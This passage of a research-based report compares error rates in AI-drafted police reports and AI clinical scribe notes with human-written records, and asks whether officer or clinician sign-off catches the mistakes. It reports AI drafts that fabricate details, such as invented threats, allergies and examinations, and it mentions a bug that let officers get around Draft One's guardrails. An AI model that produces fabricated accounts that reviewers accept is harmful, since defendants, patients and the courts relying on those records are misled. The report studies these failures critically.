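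Adding the audio component helped the hybrid find more events, raising its F1 from 56.5 to 63.1, but the share of unsupported events hardly changed, from 13.9% to 13.6%. Recording length and noise affected F1 more. The hybrid's F1 was 68.3 on recordings under two minutes, 53.0 on those over five minutes, and 49.7 on the three recordings that were mostly shouting or crowd noise. Many real encounters last far longer than any recording in the set.

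The 13.6% rate can't be assumed to hold for Draft One. Police have never used the Surrey system, which produces a list of events instead of a narrative and has no blanks for an officer to fill. An "unsupported" statement may also be true, because the event may have happened out of frame.

The recordings also heavily over-represent violent and disputed incidents, because news outlets published 24 of the 27, some of which had been shown in court, at an inquest or at a misconduct hearing. This probably made the test harder than ordinary police work. But the models' training data may have included the videos or the news coverage, which would have made the test easier.

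The reference list may omit events that both AI models missed, because the two models proposed the events and human annotators then corrected them. The researchers did not measure how closely the annotators agreed before settling their differences. They also ran each system only once, and the difference between 13.6% and 14.2% is too small to mean much with 27 videos.

Even so, about one in seven events reported by the two best systems failed the support check, although these systems had direct access to both picture and sound. Mustafa and Husain recommend that a person check every output against the footage before it enters a record.

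### Errors that officers caught

Evidence about the commercial products consists mostly of single mistakes that someone noticed. The most serious comes from Australia. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts an October 2026 ABC News story about a test of Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

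The speech recogniser may have missed the "no", or the language model may have added the threats. Either way, the draft reversed a witness's statement on a point that could affect the charge, the bail decision and her credibility if she later repeated what she had actually said. Unlike the Heber City frog, the error would not have looked odd to a supervisor.

The officer found the error during a test meant to find errors. One bad draft doesn't show how often Draft One makes such mistakes unless we know how many drafts were tested. Anecdotes can also understate the error rate, because people can only report the errors they catch. How many errors reach the final report depends partly on how much of the draft officers keep. Fradella and White report that officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

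Police officers in Lafayette, Indiana, complained about errors in Form One, Axon's form-filling tool, during a trial. Forbes obtained their emails through a public records request and reported on them in July 2026. According to the Forbes story, as quoted by Techdirt, Form One had trouble recording names and number plates correctly even when people stated them clearly in the footage. One officer wrote that he knew it had "inaccuracies that I will have to edit". Another said that a simple form he used to complete by hand in 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the errors.

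Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the tool and that the problems did not indicate how the finished product would perform. That is a fair point, but Techdirt complained that neither Axon nor the department would provide information that would let outsiders check whether the tool had improved. The emails do not give an error rate, and officers are more likely to write to a colleague about a form that went wrong than about one that didn't.

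Techdirt argues that if Form One can't get names and addresses right, there is little reason to trust Draft One with a report on an entire stop. They are different products, so Form One's errors are weak evidence about Draft One, but both have difficulty with names and plates. Speech recognition often relies on surrounding words, which give few clues to a name like "Kowalczyk" or a plate fragment like "7KB". An officer can look up a plate to correct it, but has to go back to the recording to check whether a witness mentioned threats.

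### What Axon has measured

Axon's main published study is the blind comparison that Kulkarni and colleagues summarised. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* describes it more fully. Axon started with 200 reports that officers had written alone and 80 written with Draft One, all from the same three months and from agencies that let Axon use their data for product development. It then filtered them by incident type and length (150 to 1,200 words) and ended up with 59 in each group. Each outside expert received ten reports, and two experts read each report.

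Kulkarni and colleagues wrote of 113 pairs of reports, but each group had 59 reports, so the figure evidently refers to ratings.

Boulder's website overstates the study's design by calling it a randomised controlled trial. The study randomised which expert read which report, but not which officers used Draft One or for which incidents. If keener writers adopted the software first, or officers saved it for easy cases, those reports would have scored better even without it.

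The bigger problem is that the experts did not score accuracy, so an invented detail could raise a report's marks. Axon defined a complete narrative as one with specific details that help the reader understand the scene. By that definition, a report that gave the suspect a red jacket he never wore would seem more complete than one that didn't mention his clothes.

Axon also counted the forceful words each report used about suspects, such as "run" rather than "walk". Reports written with Draft One scored 0.76 and officers' own reports 1.9, a statistically significant difference. Axon suggests that the milder wording may better respect the presumption of innocence. That is a benefit if officers tend to exaggerate. But if the suspect did run, "walked" is an error, even though it improves the report's score.

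In its summary, Axon credits the results partly to calibration that "ensures that the generated narratives remain factual and reliable", but the study did not test that claim. Axon (2024) was already citing the study in April 2024, so the software the study describes is more than two and a half years old. The same announcement mentions two internal studies of racial bias on 382 sample reports. Those addressed a separate question, since a tool can be free of racial bias and still get facts wrong.

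Kulkarni and colleagues also report that users rated the drafts 4.46 out of 5 on average. This is good evidence that officers liked the drafts, but it would be better evidence of accuracy if they had first checked the drafts against the recordings. In a later blind rating of 80 reports, senior officers did score accuracy, along with other qualities.

### How accurate are officers on their own?

A department can't decide whether to use the software from its error rate alone. It also needs to know how often officers make mistakes when they write reports themselves, because they too mishear, forget and mix people up, and may be typing while tired at the end of a shift. Some officers watch the footage before they write and others work from memory, so unaided reports vary in how carefully they are written.

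Officers can also include false statements in reports on purpose. After a Chicago police officer shot and killed 17-year-old Laquan McDonald in 2014, several officers wrote in their reports that he was moving towards them with a knife. Dashboard video released the following year showed him walking away. Like the Australian draft, the case shows that a grave error can get into a report, but not how often this happens.

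The officer-only group in Axon's study gives a rough indication of the quality of reports written without AI. Experts rated the completeness of these reports as poor or very poor in 24 of 118 ratings (about 20%), compared with 17 of 118 (about 14%) for reports written with Draft One. On Axon's scale, "poor" meant that five or six relevant descriptions were missing or too vague. If the experts were right, omissions are common even in reports written without AI. Their ratings don't measure how many of the details officers included were false.

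Anyone making a fair comparison would also have to decide what to count. Suppose an officer writes 20 statements unaided and gets 2% of them wrong, while the software helps produce a report of 40 statements with 1.5% wrong. The assisted report is more accurate per statement, but if the errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one is about 45%, compared with 33% for the shorter report. A prosecutor who relies on one crucial sentence might prefer the error rate per statement, while a defence lawyer looking for any false statement would care more about the chance of at least one error. The shorter report may also leave out something that matters, so a fair comparison would have to include omissions as well.

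Many departments already have what they need for such a comparison, because they kept footage from before they bought the software and the reports that officers wrote unaided. A department could run the software on those recordings, as the Australian test did with one case, and have an independent judge check both texts against the video. This would put the software at some disadvantage, because officers in the old footage had no reason to describe aloud what they saw, and nobody would have edited the drafts.

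## How often are drafted clinical notes wrong?

Many studies have measured errors in AI scribes' notes, and their results range from about one note in twenty to almost every note. The results vary mostly because the studies counted different things and some were stricter than others. Clinical notes are easier to test than police reports because actors can play patients and researchers can give the same recording to several products. All the rates for AI scribes below are for first drafts.

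### Ontario's test of 20 systems

The Canadian province of Ontario keeps a list of approved AI scribes that health professionals can buy. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, chose them through a tender, and the list took effect in April 2025. During the tender, the agency gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on 12 May 2026, describes the problems they found in the notes from the 20 approved systems.

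Every system made at least one kind of error. Nine of the 20 (45%) fabricated details. Some notes added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Others included "no masses found" or described the patient as anxious, though neither had come up. Twelve systems (60%) recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen (85%) missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests, and six of them missed such details in both. The auditor's chart of error types shows only those six, so it understates the omissions.

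These are shares of systems, not notes. If each system wrote one note per recording, there were 40 notes. Nine systems fabricated something in one or both of their notes, so between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained a fabricated detail. The mental health omissions occurred in 23 notes (58%), because 11 systems made them in one note and six in both.

Two recordings are a narrow basis for judging a product. If one contained a drug name that was hard to hear, that word could explain most of the 12 wrong drugs. But the procedure also gave vendors a chance to look better than they were, because they processed the recordings themselves and sent in the notes with a signed statement that the notes were unedited. The auditor pointed out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result.

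Accuracy hardly affected which systems won approval. It was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scored stage of the tender (about 4%), while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). The approved systems averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. There was no minimum accuracy score, so a system could have scored zero and still reached the 371 total points it needed.

The auditor recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario rejected the first recommendation, saying the combined weight of the mandatory and scored criteria was appropriate. But the mandatory criteria belonged to an earlier stage, in which vendors vouched for their own compliance. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, citing security and privacy but not accuracy. It will also consider live demonstrations, and will ask vendors whether their software could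 require clinicians to confirm that they have reviewed each note.

The Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement accepted all five recommendations addressed to it, but they concerned other government uses of AI. The government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. The auditor's office checks progress after two years and again after five.

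### What doctors noticed at UC Davis

The most reassuring figure comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that 94.7% of the rated drafts from real visits were free from significant errors. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors.

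The doctors looked for four types of error and rated each one from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it was rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Fabricated detail | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were more common, but doctors were twice as likely to rate fabricated details as dangerous. They rated the danger from fabricated details at 4 or 5 in 22% of the drafts that had them, compared with 11% for omissions.

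The 94.7% figure excludes only drafts with "significant" errors, meaning those rated 4 or 5. One such error was a false statement that the patient had diabetes, and another was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Errors rated 3 did not count, although one draft at that level wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone. Only 68% of the drafts raised no concerns at all, so the same ratings could be reported as showing that 19 in 20 drafts were fine or that nearly one in three had something wrong.

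Even the 5.3% with a dangerous error may be too low. The doctors typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, using their own knowledge of it rather than a transcript, so errors they didn't notice weren't counted. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, so the sample may favour doctors who liked the tool or visits that went smoothly. But a doctor who was in the room can recognise errors that a transcript wouldn't reveal, such as when the draft misstates an examination finding that nobody said aloud.

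The vendor also supplied editing data for 960 of the 7,545 notes. Doctors left 143 of these (14.9%) unchanged. In the median note, they changed 9.0% of the words. Averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, while family doctors changed 8.3%.

The editing data don't measure how often the drafts were wrong, because a doctor can rewrite a correct paragraph to suit their own style or fix a dangerous dose by changing one number. Since about two thirds of the rated drafts raised no concerns, many of the untouched notes may have needed no changes. The data also don't show whether the doctors corrected the 19 drafts with dangerous errors.

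### One note in three

In a newer study, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and checked every note against a transcript. They found at least one verified error in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%). The rates were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3% for the products the team calls A, B and C. The team had no version numbers for the products and warns against ranking them, partly because A received transcripts while the other two received audio.

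None of the 142 consultations involved real patients. Fifty-seven were British primary care appointments in which real clinicians saw actors, 45 were American outpatient encounters from a research collection, and the team wrote the other 40. Thirty of those 40 contained planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. The planted details did not inflate the overall error rate. Errors appeared in 18.3% of the notes on those 30 consultations, compared with 43.4% of the notes on the British appointments.

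AI models did most of the checking, in three steps:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, 11 of them looking for one particular kind of error, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue.
2. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each compared these with the full transcript, under instructions to reject any that they could reasonably defend. A third model, GPT-5.4, settled disagreements.
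3. About one in ten survived, leaving 618 findings. Some were duplicates, and the team estimates that there were about 265 distinct errors.

Clinicians then checked samples without knowing which items the models had accepted as errors. A doctor on the team confirmed 20 of 21 accepted items, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But the two also judged all 13 rejected items in their samples to be real errors. Either the models had rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't show which explanation is right.

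The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note recorded half the actual dose of paracetamol, and a third listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps.

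When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note contained an examination section describing a rash.

Some of these errors would be rarer in a clinic. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex, and they had to infer the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error drops to 24.8%. An invented aspirin allergy is harder to excuse, because the scribe could have left the field blank. The lead author lists an affiliation with Composo, an AI company, but the team did not test any product of its own.

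### Why the rates differ so much

Fox and colleagues also used 115 of their notes to measure how much the error rate depends on the checker and the standard it applies. The full panel of models found an error in 27.8% of the notes. GPT-5.5 alone, with the same strict instructions, found an error in 54.8%. The team then gave Opus 5 a looser standard, asking it to count anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor or arguable. It found an error in 96.5%.

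*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the three-scribe test, describes similar swings in error rates in vendors' own research. The share of notes with a flagged error fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when Vachhani and colleagues counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. In a study by Bergman and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of one product's notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2%. The companion paper points out that Bergman and colleagues all work for the product's vendor.

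The main results so far look less contradictory once the table shows what each one counted.

| Source | Consultations | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Ontario | Two simulated | Systems that fabricated a detail in either test | 45% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real visits, 2024 | Notes with an error posing serious risk | 5.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same visits | Notes with any concern | 32% |
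| Fox and colleagues | Acted or scripted, 2026 | Notes with an error that survived strict checking | 31.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | A fifth of the same notes | Notes with anything a reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

The error rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the standard applied, because a system has more chances to fail than a single note, and a note has more than a single sentence. Fox and colleagues cite work by Asgari and colleagues, also affiliated with a vendor, in which doctors found fabricated details in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. By the formula used earlier for police reports, a 30-sentence note with that error rate has a 36% chance of containing at least one fabricated detail if the errors are independent, which is close to one note in three.

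The 32% from UC Davis and the 31.3% from the three-scribe test are close largely by coincidence, so they don't confirm each other. The UC Davis figure includes trivial errors that doctors happened to notice, while the three-scribe figure covers only errors that withstood an attempt to reject them. Omissions allow a fairer comparison, since both teams counted the notes that had at least one, which were 18% at UC Davis and 15.4% in the three-scribe test. The methods were still very different, so the agreement is encouraging but proves little.

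Using simulated rather than real consultations has a less predictable effect. Simulations can be deliberately harder than ordinary work. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes its scenarios as a stress test and reports lower quality scores than studies of scribes in actual clinics. But simulations can also be easier, because actors tend to speak in turn and stick to the point, while real consultations are longer and messier.

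A more important difference is that a simulation usually comes with a recording and someone with time to check the note against it. In a real clinic, the busy doctor who used the tool is often the one judging its accuracy. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, doctors used a five-point scale to rate how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. Microsoft's DAX averaged 2.7 and its competitor Nabla 2.8, roughly "occasionally", which is compatible with almost any of the rates in the table.

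A clinic can reasonably start by estimating that a quarter to a third of drafts will need correcting, though a stricter reader will find more. The 5.3% figure from UC Davis is a better estimate of how many drafts could seriously harm a patient if nobody corrected them, but it comes from 2024 software and doctors' own impressions. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft a day.

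### Eleven scribes against 18 clinicians

The largest direct comparison of notes by AI scribes and clinicians appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, recorded five simulated primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from the recordings (University of Washington, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it, according to NEJM Clinician.

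The raters used a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), a standard questionnaire. This version covers ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination, with a maximum score of 50. The clinicians' notes scored higher than the scribes' in all five cases and, on average, for all ten qualities. The gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain, where The Hospitalist gives average scores of 43.8 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the scribes. Gaps were also especially wide when there was background noise or people spoke through masks.

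These scores measure quality, so they can't be converted into a count of false statements. A note can lose points for being disorganised or long-winded even if every fact in it is right. Raters can also disagree badly on this questionnaire. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The Annals result is more dependable because six raters scored each note, and a few harsh raters couldn't explain a gap of more than 23 points.

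Contracts with the vendors prevented the researchers from reporting results for individual products, so a clinic can't tell how well its own scribe performed. The comparison also probably made the clinicians' notes look better than they would be in practice, because they wrote from a recording, outside a real clinic, without having to examine a patient or hurry to the next appointment.

### Notes written without AI

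In everyday practice, clinicians' own notes are much less reliable than readers might expect from the Annals scores. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) compared transcripts of 49 filmed visits with the notes that 11 clinicians wrote at clinics without scribes of any kind. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. The notes omitted most of the issues that patients raised. The team suspects that templates caused many of the unsupported statements, because they insert standard text that the clinician may not check.

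Weiner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded their appointments with 36 doctors. Across 105 visits, the doctors' notes contained 181 false findings and left out 455 things they should have included, an average of 1.7 false findings and 4.3 omissions per visit.

Emergency doctors often record examinations that observers do not see them perform. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), trained observers followed nine doctors in specialist training through 180 patient encounters between 2016 and 2018. The doctors thought the research was about how they used their time. The observers confirmed 53.2% of the 1,429 examinations of body parts or organ systems that the notes recorded and an observer could have verified. Recordings of the encounters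 confirmed questions about symptoms for only 38.5% of the organ systems that the notes listed as covered. Excluding a stock statement that all other systems were negative raises that figure to 54.2%.

Records of examinations that never happened, one of the more alarming errors in the three-scribe test, were common long before AI scribes. But the doctors' false entries were mostly in places where they mattered less. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 recorded ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with 3 of 55 recorded examinations of the abdomen or genital area. A doctor who pads a note usually knows which parts are padding. Nobody has shown that an AI scribe's inventions are also mostly in the less important parts, and the aspirin allergy in the chest pain consultation suggests they may not be.

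Hospital notes have similar problems. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals, where the most junior doctor usually takes the notes. Of 1,230 points that mattered directly to the patient's care, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. In one case the patient said "I still feel nauseous" and the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". The junior doctors' accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, a wider range than that of the three commercial scribes, although the two studies measured different things.

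These studies show that a note isn't trustworthy just because a human wrote it. They can't show whether AI has made notes better or worse, because each team defined errors differently. Finding out would require the same people to judge AI and human notes on the same visits.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study for Suki, which sells an AI scribe, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) compared AI notes with notes written by specialists. The specialists had not been at the visits and worked from recordings of 97 real outpatient visits from October 2024. Reviewers who didn't know which notes were which found fabricated details in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. They rated the AI notes more thorough (4.22 out of 5 against 3.80) but slightly less accurate (3.98 against 4.13), and preferred the AI notes overall by 47% to 39%.

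The company would have benefited from a better result on fabrication, which makes this one more believable. But its recordings were probably easier than average. Only 126 of the 930 visits it screened qualified, after the team excluded recordings that could identify a patient or were too poor to transcribe. The specialists' 20% also doesn't quite represent ordinary notes, because these doctors had the recording to consult and no memory of the patient.

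Results from working clinics are more favorable to the software than those of the Annals study. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from a hospital's outpatient appointments. The AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' own scored 34.6. Here too, the AI notes did better on thoroughness and slightly worse on accuracy. Morey and colleagues compared the AI scribe Abridge with human scribes over 710 encounters in emergency departments. According to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of such research, quality was comparable for adults but lower with the AI for children.

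The most likely reason for the conflict with the Annals study is that the clinicians wrote their notes under different conditions. The outpatient trial used notes from a normal working day, with the gaps that Weiner and colleagues found, while the Annals clinicians worked from a recording. The software also differed. The hospital tested one product and the Annals team tested 11, some of which may have been poor. In both the Suki and outpatient comparisons, the AI drafts left out less than the clinicians' notes, but somewhat more of what they included was wrong.

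## Does the officer's or clinician's sign-off catch the errors?

When critics raise errors in drafts, vendors and agencies usually point to the person who signs. Axon's press kit for the launch of Draft One lists officer review and approval of every draft first among its safeguards, according to Criminal Legal News. Police1, a news site for police, advises agencies that officers must read every line and be ready to vouch for every word, and that supervisors who approve a report take on the same responsibility. Clinics rely on the clinician's signature in much the same way.

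Sign-off catches errors only if signers look for them and can find them. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026), a paper on training doctors to use AI scribes, argues that the published evidence establishes neither. Studies of scribes in clinics have mostly measured time, workload and burnout, so most of the evidence about checking comes from related tasks, such as doctors answering patients' messages and police supervisors rating reports.

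### Absurd, plausible and missing

An absurd sentence is easy to catch because it contradicts what any reader already knows. The Heber City sergeant could tell without the recording that the report was wrong to say an officer had turned into a frog.

A plausible false detail is hard to catch by reading the report alone. According to Criminal Legal News, prosecutors in King County, Washington, cited a report that placed an officer at a scene where he had not been. Officers often go to one another's scenes, so the sentence would look normal to a supervisor and perhaps to the officer who signed it. To catch such an error, the signer has to compare the text with the recording or their own memory.

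Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no sentence to doubt. The signer has to recall the encounter and notice that part of it isn't in the draft. In the invented traffic stop, the draft left out the driver's "Not me," and nothing in the text showed that it was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians who reviewed text without the source document caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions that researchers had planted. People have done better in other studies, but on easier tasks. The best AI checkers in the paper found 24.6% to 36.9% of planted omissions, so using a second program to check the draft would not solve the problem yet.

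Replaying the recording would expose many plausible falsehoods and omissions, but it takes time, and someone who uses the software to save time has little reason to do it.

Without the recording, the signer depends on memory, and reading a finished draft is a poor way to recall what happened. An officer writing a report has to decide what the driver said before writing it down, whereas an officer reading a draft already has the sentence and only has to feel that nothing is wrong. Ian Adams, the criminologist and former officer, said on RTI International's podcast that "writing is the act of thinking". Raka and colleagues likewise describe writing as effortful thinking, while a fluent draft is easy to accept quickly.

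Two other guests on the podcast described how automation bias sets in. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, said people are vigilant about a new tool's output at first, but "then they get comfy". Anthony Berghammer, the data scientist, said good prose encourages skimming, because officers may feel that the draft reads better than anything they could write. When an officer writes a report alone, a muddled sentence can be a useful warning that the officer was unsure what happened. A language model's fluency removes that warning, because the model can write an equally smooth sentence from a clear transcript or a garbled one.

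Signers who feel sure of what they saw may be no better at catching errors. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote witness statements with the help of GPT, OpenAI's language model. Among those who used GPT in its ordinary form, people who believed they had understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what it wrote.

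A second group used a version of GPT with instructions based on a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. Their sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall more closely. The experiment was too limited to show how large either effect is, because it had only 28 participants and no group that wrote without AI. But it is a reason to doubt an officer's assurance that they would have noticed a mistake.

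### When researchers plant errors

For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether primary care doctors would catch errors in AI-written replies to patients' messages. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

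The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal properly with the errors, which implies a group of only about 20. Participants submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Even so, 75% considered AI drafts safe and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload.

If doctors missed the error in two thirds of the faulty drafts but left only about 40% of those drafts untouched, then they edited roughly a quarter of them without catching the error. They had read at least part of the text closely enough to want to improve it, so edits to a draft are weak evidence that anyone has checked the facts.

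These results don't transfer directly to AI scribes. A doctor who signs a note soon after a visit can remember the patient, which should make some errors easier to spot than in a reply to a message. But a clinical note usually contains more statements than a short reply, and the doctor may sign it at the end of a long day.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a more encouraging study of notes that doctors dictated to speech recognition software. Checking the notes reduced the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, but professional transcriptionists had gone through them before the doctors signed. The doctors had also composed the sentences themselves, so they knew what each one was supposed to say. A doctor checking an AI scribe's draft lacks that advantage because they are seeing the wording for the first time.

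Clinicians report very different levels of checking. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors, 141 of whom used AI scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly everything the software produced, 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Some of the 16% may have had better software or simpler consultations, but others may have read less carefully, and a survey can't show which.

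About half of the users (52%) considered the errors insignificant or minor, but they could judge only the errors they had noticed. If a doctor overlooks an invented allergy, the figures don't include it. Users also reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room (38%) and when the patient had a complex medical history (35%). The doctor has more to remember in those consultations, so errors are probably also harder to catch.

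A straightforward, direct test of AI scribes would have clinicians see actors playing patients, receive drafts with planted errors, and sign them as they normally do. According to Raka and colleagues, nobody has measured whether trainee doctors catch the errors in their drafts or whether the notes they sign are accurate. The editing data from UC Davis don't fill this gap because they don't show which errors survived.

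### What 92 supervisors noticed

A supervisor normally gives police reports a second check. Adams and colleagues tested supervisors' judgment in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (May 2026). They recruited 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, who had been approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The reviewers gave 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One, according to the ACLU, but the reviewers didn't know which.

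The supervisors' guesses about which reports had involved AI were no better than chance. A computer analysis found that the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read, but the supervisors' ratings were not related to those measures.

| What the team measured | Result for AI-assisted reports |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | No reliable difference |
| Accuracy | Lower (*p* = .038), roughly a fall from the 50th to the 36th percentile |
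| Approval | About 22%, the same as for other reports |

Accuracy here means how accurate a report seemed to reviewers. Adams calls it "perceived accuracy", and the published summaries don't mention reviewers seeing any footage. Without footage, a supervisor can notice that a report contradicts itself or puts an arrest before the reason for it, but can't tell whether the suspect ran or walked. So the lower rating is not an error rate, and some of the reports that seemed accurate may have contained plausible falsehoods.

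The statistical evidence is also modest. A *p*-value of .038 means that if AI had no effect on the ratings, a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. But the team examined six qualities. If those were independent and AI affected none of them, at least one would have a *p*-value that low about 21% of the time.

All six estimates were unfavorable to the AI-assisted reports, which the team counts as further evidence (*p* = .031). That p-value is the chance of six coin tosses all landing the same way. But a reviewer who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on several qualities at once, so the ratings are less independent than coin tosses. The result is a good reason for a larger study with footage, but it is too weak to settle whether Draft One makes reports less accurate.

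The approval rates show more about how well supervisors work as a safeguard. The reviewers rejected nearly four in five reports, so they weren't approving everything automatically. Yet they approved AI-assisted reports just as often as the others, despite rating them lower on accuracy, and also on completeness in an area where a tool that works only from a transcript is bound to miss things.

The study could still have missed a small difference. If the reviewers spread their ratings evenly, only about 88 of the 354 ratings were for AI-assisted reports, so the result is compatible with a true gap in approval of up to about ten percentage points.

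These results are consistent with Axon's own blind study, which favoured Draft One on terminology and coherence but did not score accuracy. A report can be better written and still seem less accurate. The title of Adams and colleagues' paper presumably refers to this. Adams said on the podcast that he had never seen an officer get into trouble under cross-examination over a misspelled word, but that wrong or missing facts often cause trouble.

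The team advises against relying on supervisors to recognise AI-written text, and recommends retraining them on what quality means in a document for prosecutors, judges and other readers outside the police. Better training would help with reports that are vague or hard to follow, but a sergeant would still need access to the recording to spot a plausible invented detail.

### Squirrels, quotas and signatures

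Axon has built several features into Draft One to make officers pay attention. In addition to the bracketed blanks, an agency can have the software insert nonsense sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene (ACLU, 2024). The officer has to find and delete these sentences before filing the report.

A nonsense sentence planted in the draft can reveal that an officer signed without reading, but it tests only whether the officer notices absurd text. An officer can skim a page for a mention of squirrels in a few seconds without checking whether the driver really admitted to drinking. Officers who pass the test every day may even become overconfident in their checking.

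A more demanding version would plant plausible falsehoods, such as the wrong colour for a car, and block the report until the officer had corrected them. This would come much closer to testing whether officers catch believable errors. It would also be risky in a live case, because the officer might come to believe the false detail, or a software fault might let it through. According to EFF, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a similar fault, a bug that had let officers get around its guardrails at least three times.

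Minimum-edit requirements have a different weakness, which is that an officer can meet them without correcting any errors. A 10% requirement, like the one in the Warren pilot, comes to 40 words in a 400-word draft. An officer can add 40 words about the suspect's clothes and leave every existing sentence unchanged. The added description may be valuable, but it doesn't correct a false admission two paragraphs earlier. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment who edited faulty drafts but missed the errors would have met many such requirements.

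The acknowledgement at the end of the report makes clear who is responsible for it, and an officer who knows they may have to defend the report in court has a reason to read it carefully. But under Axon's default wording, the officer confirms only that the text matches their recollection, which they can do honestly without opening the recording. If the officer never heard what a passenger said, or has forgotten it, the statement does not protect against errors in the report's account of it.

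Searching for errors seems to work better than simply reading. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was either accurate or contained false information. The false version damaged their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

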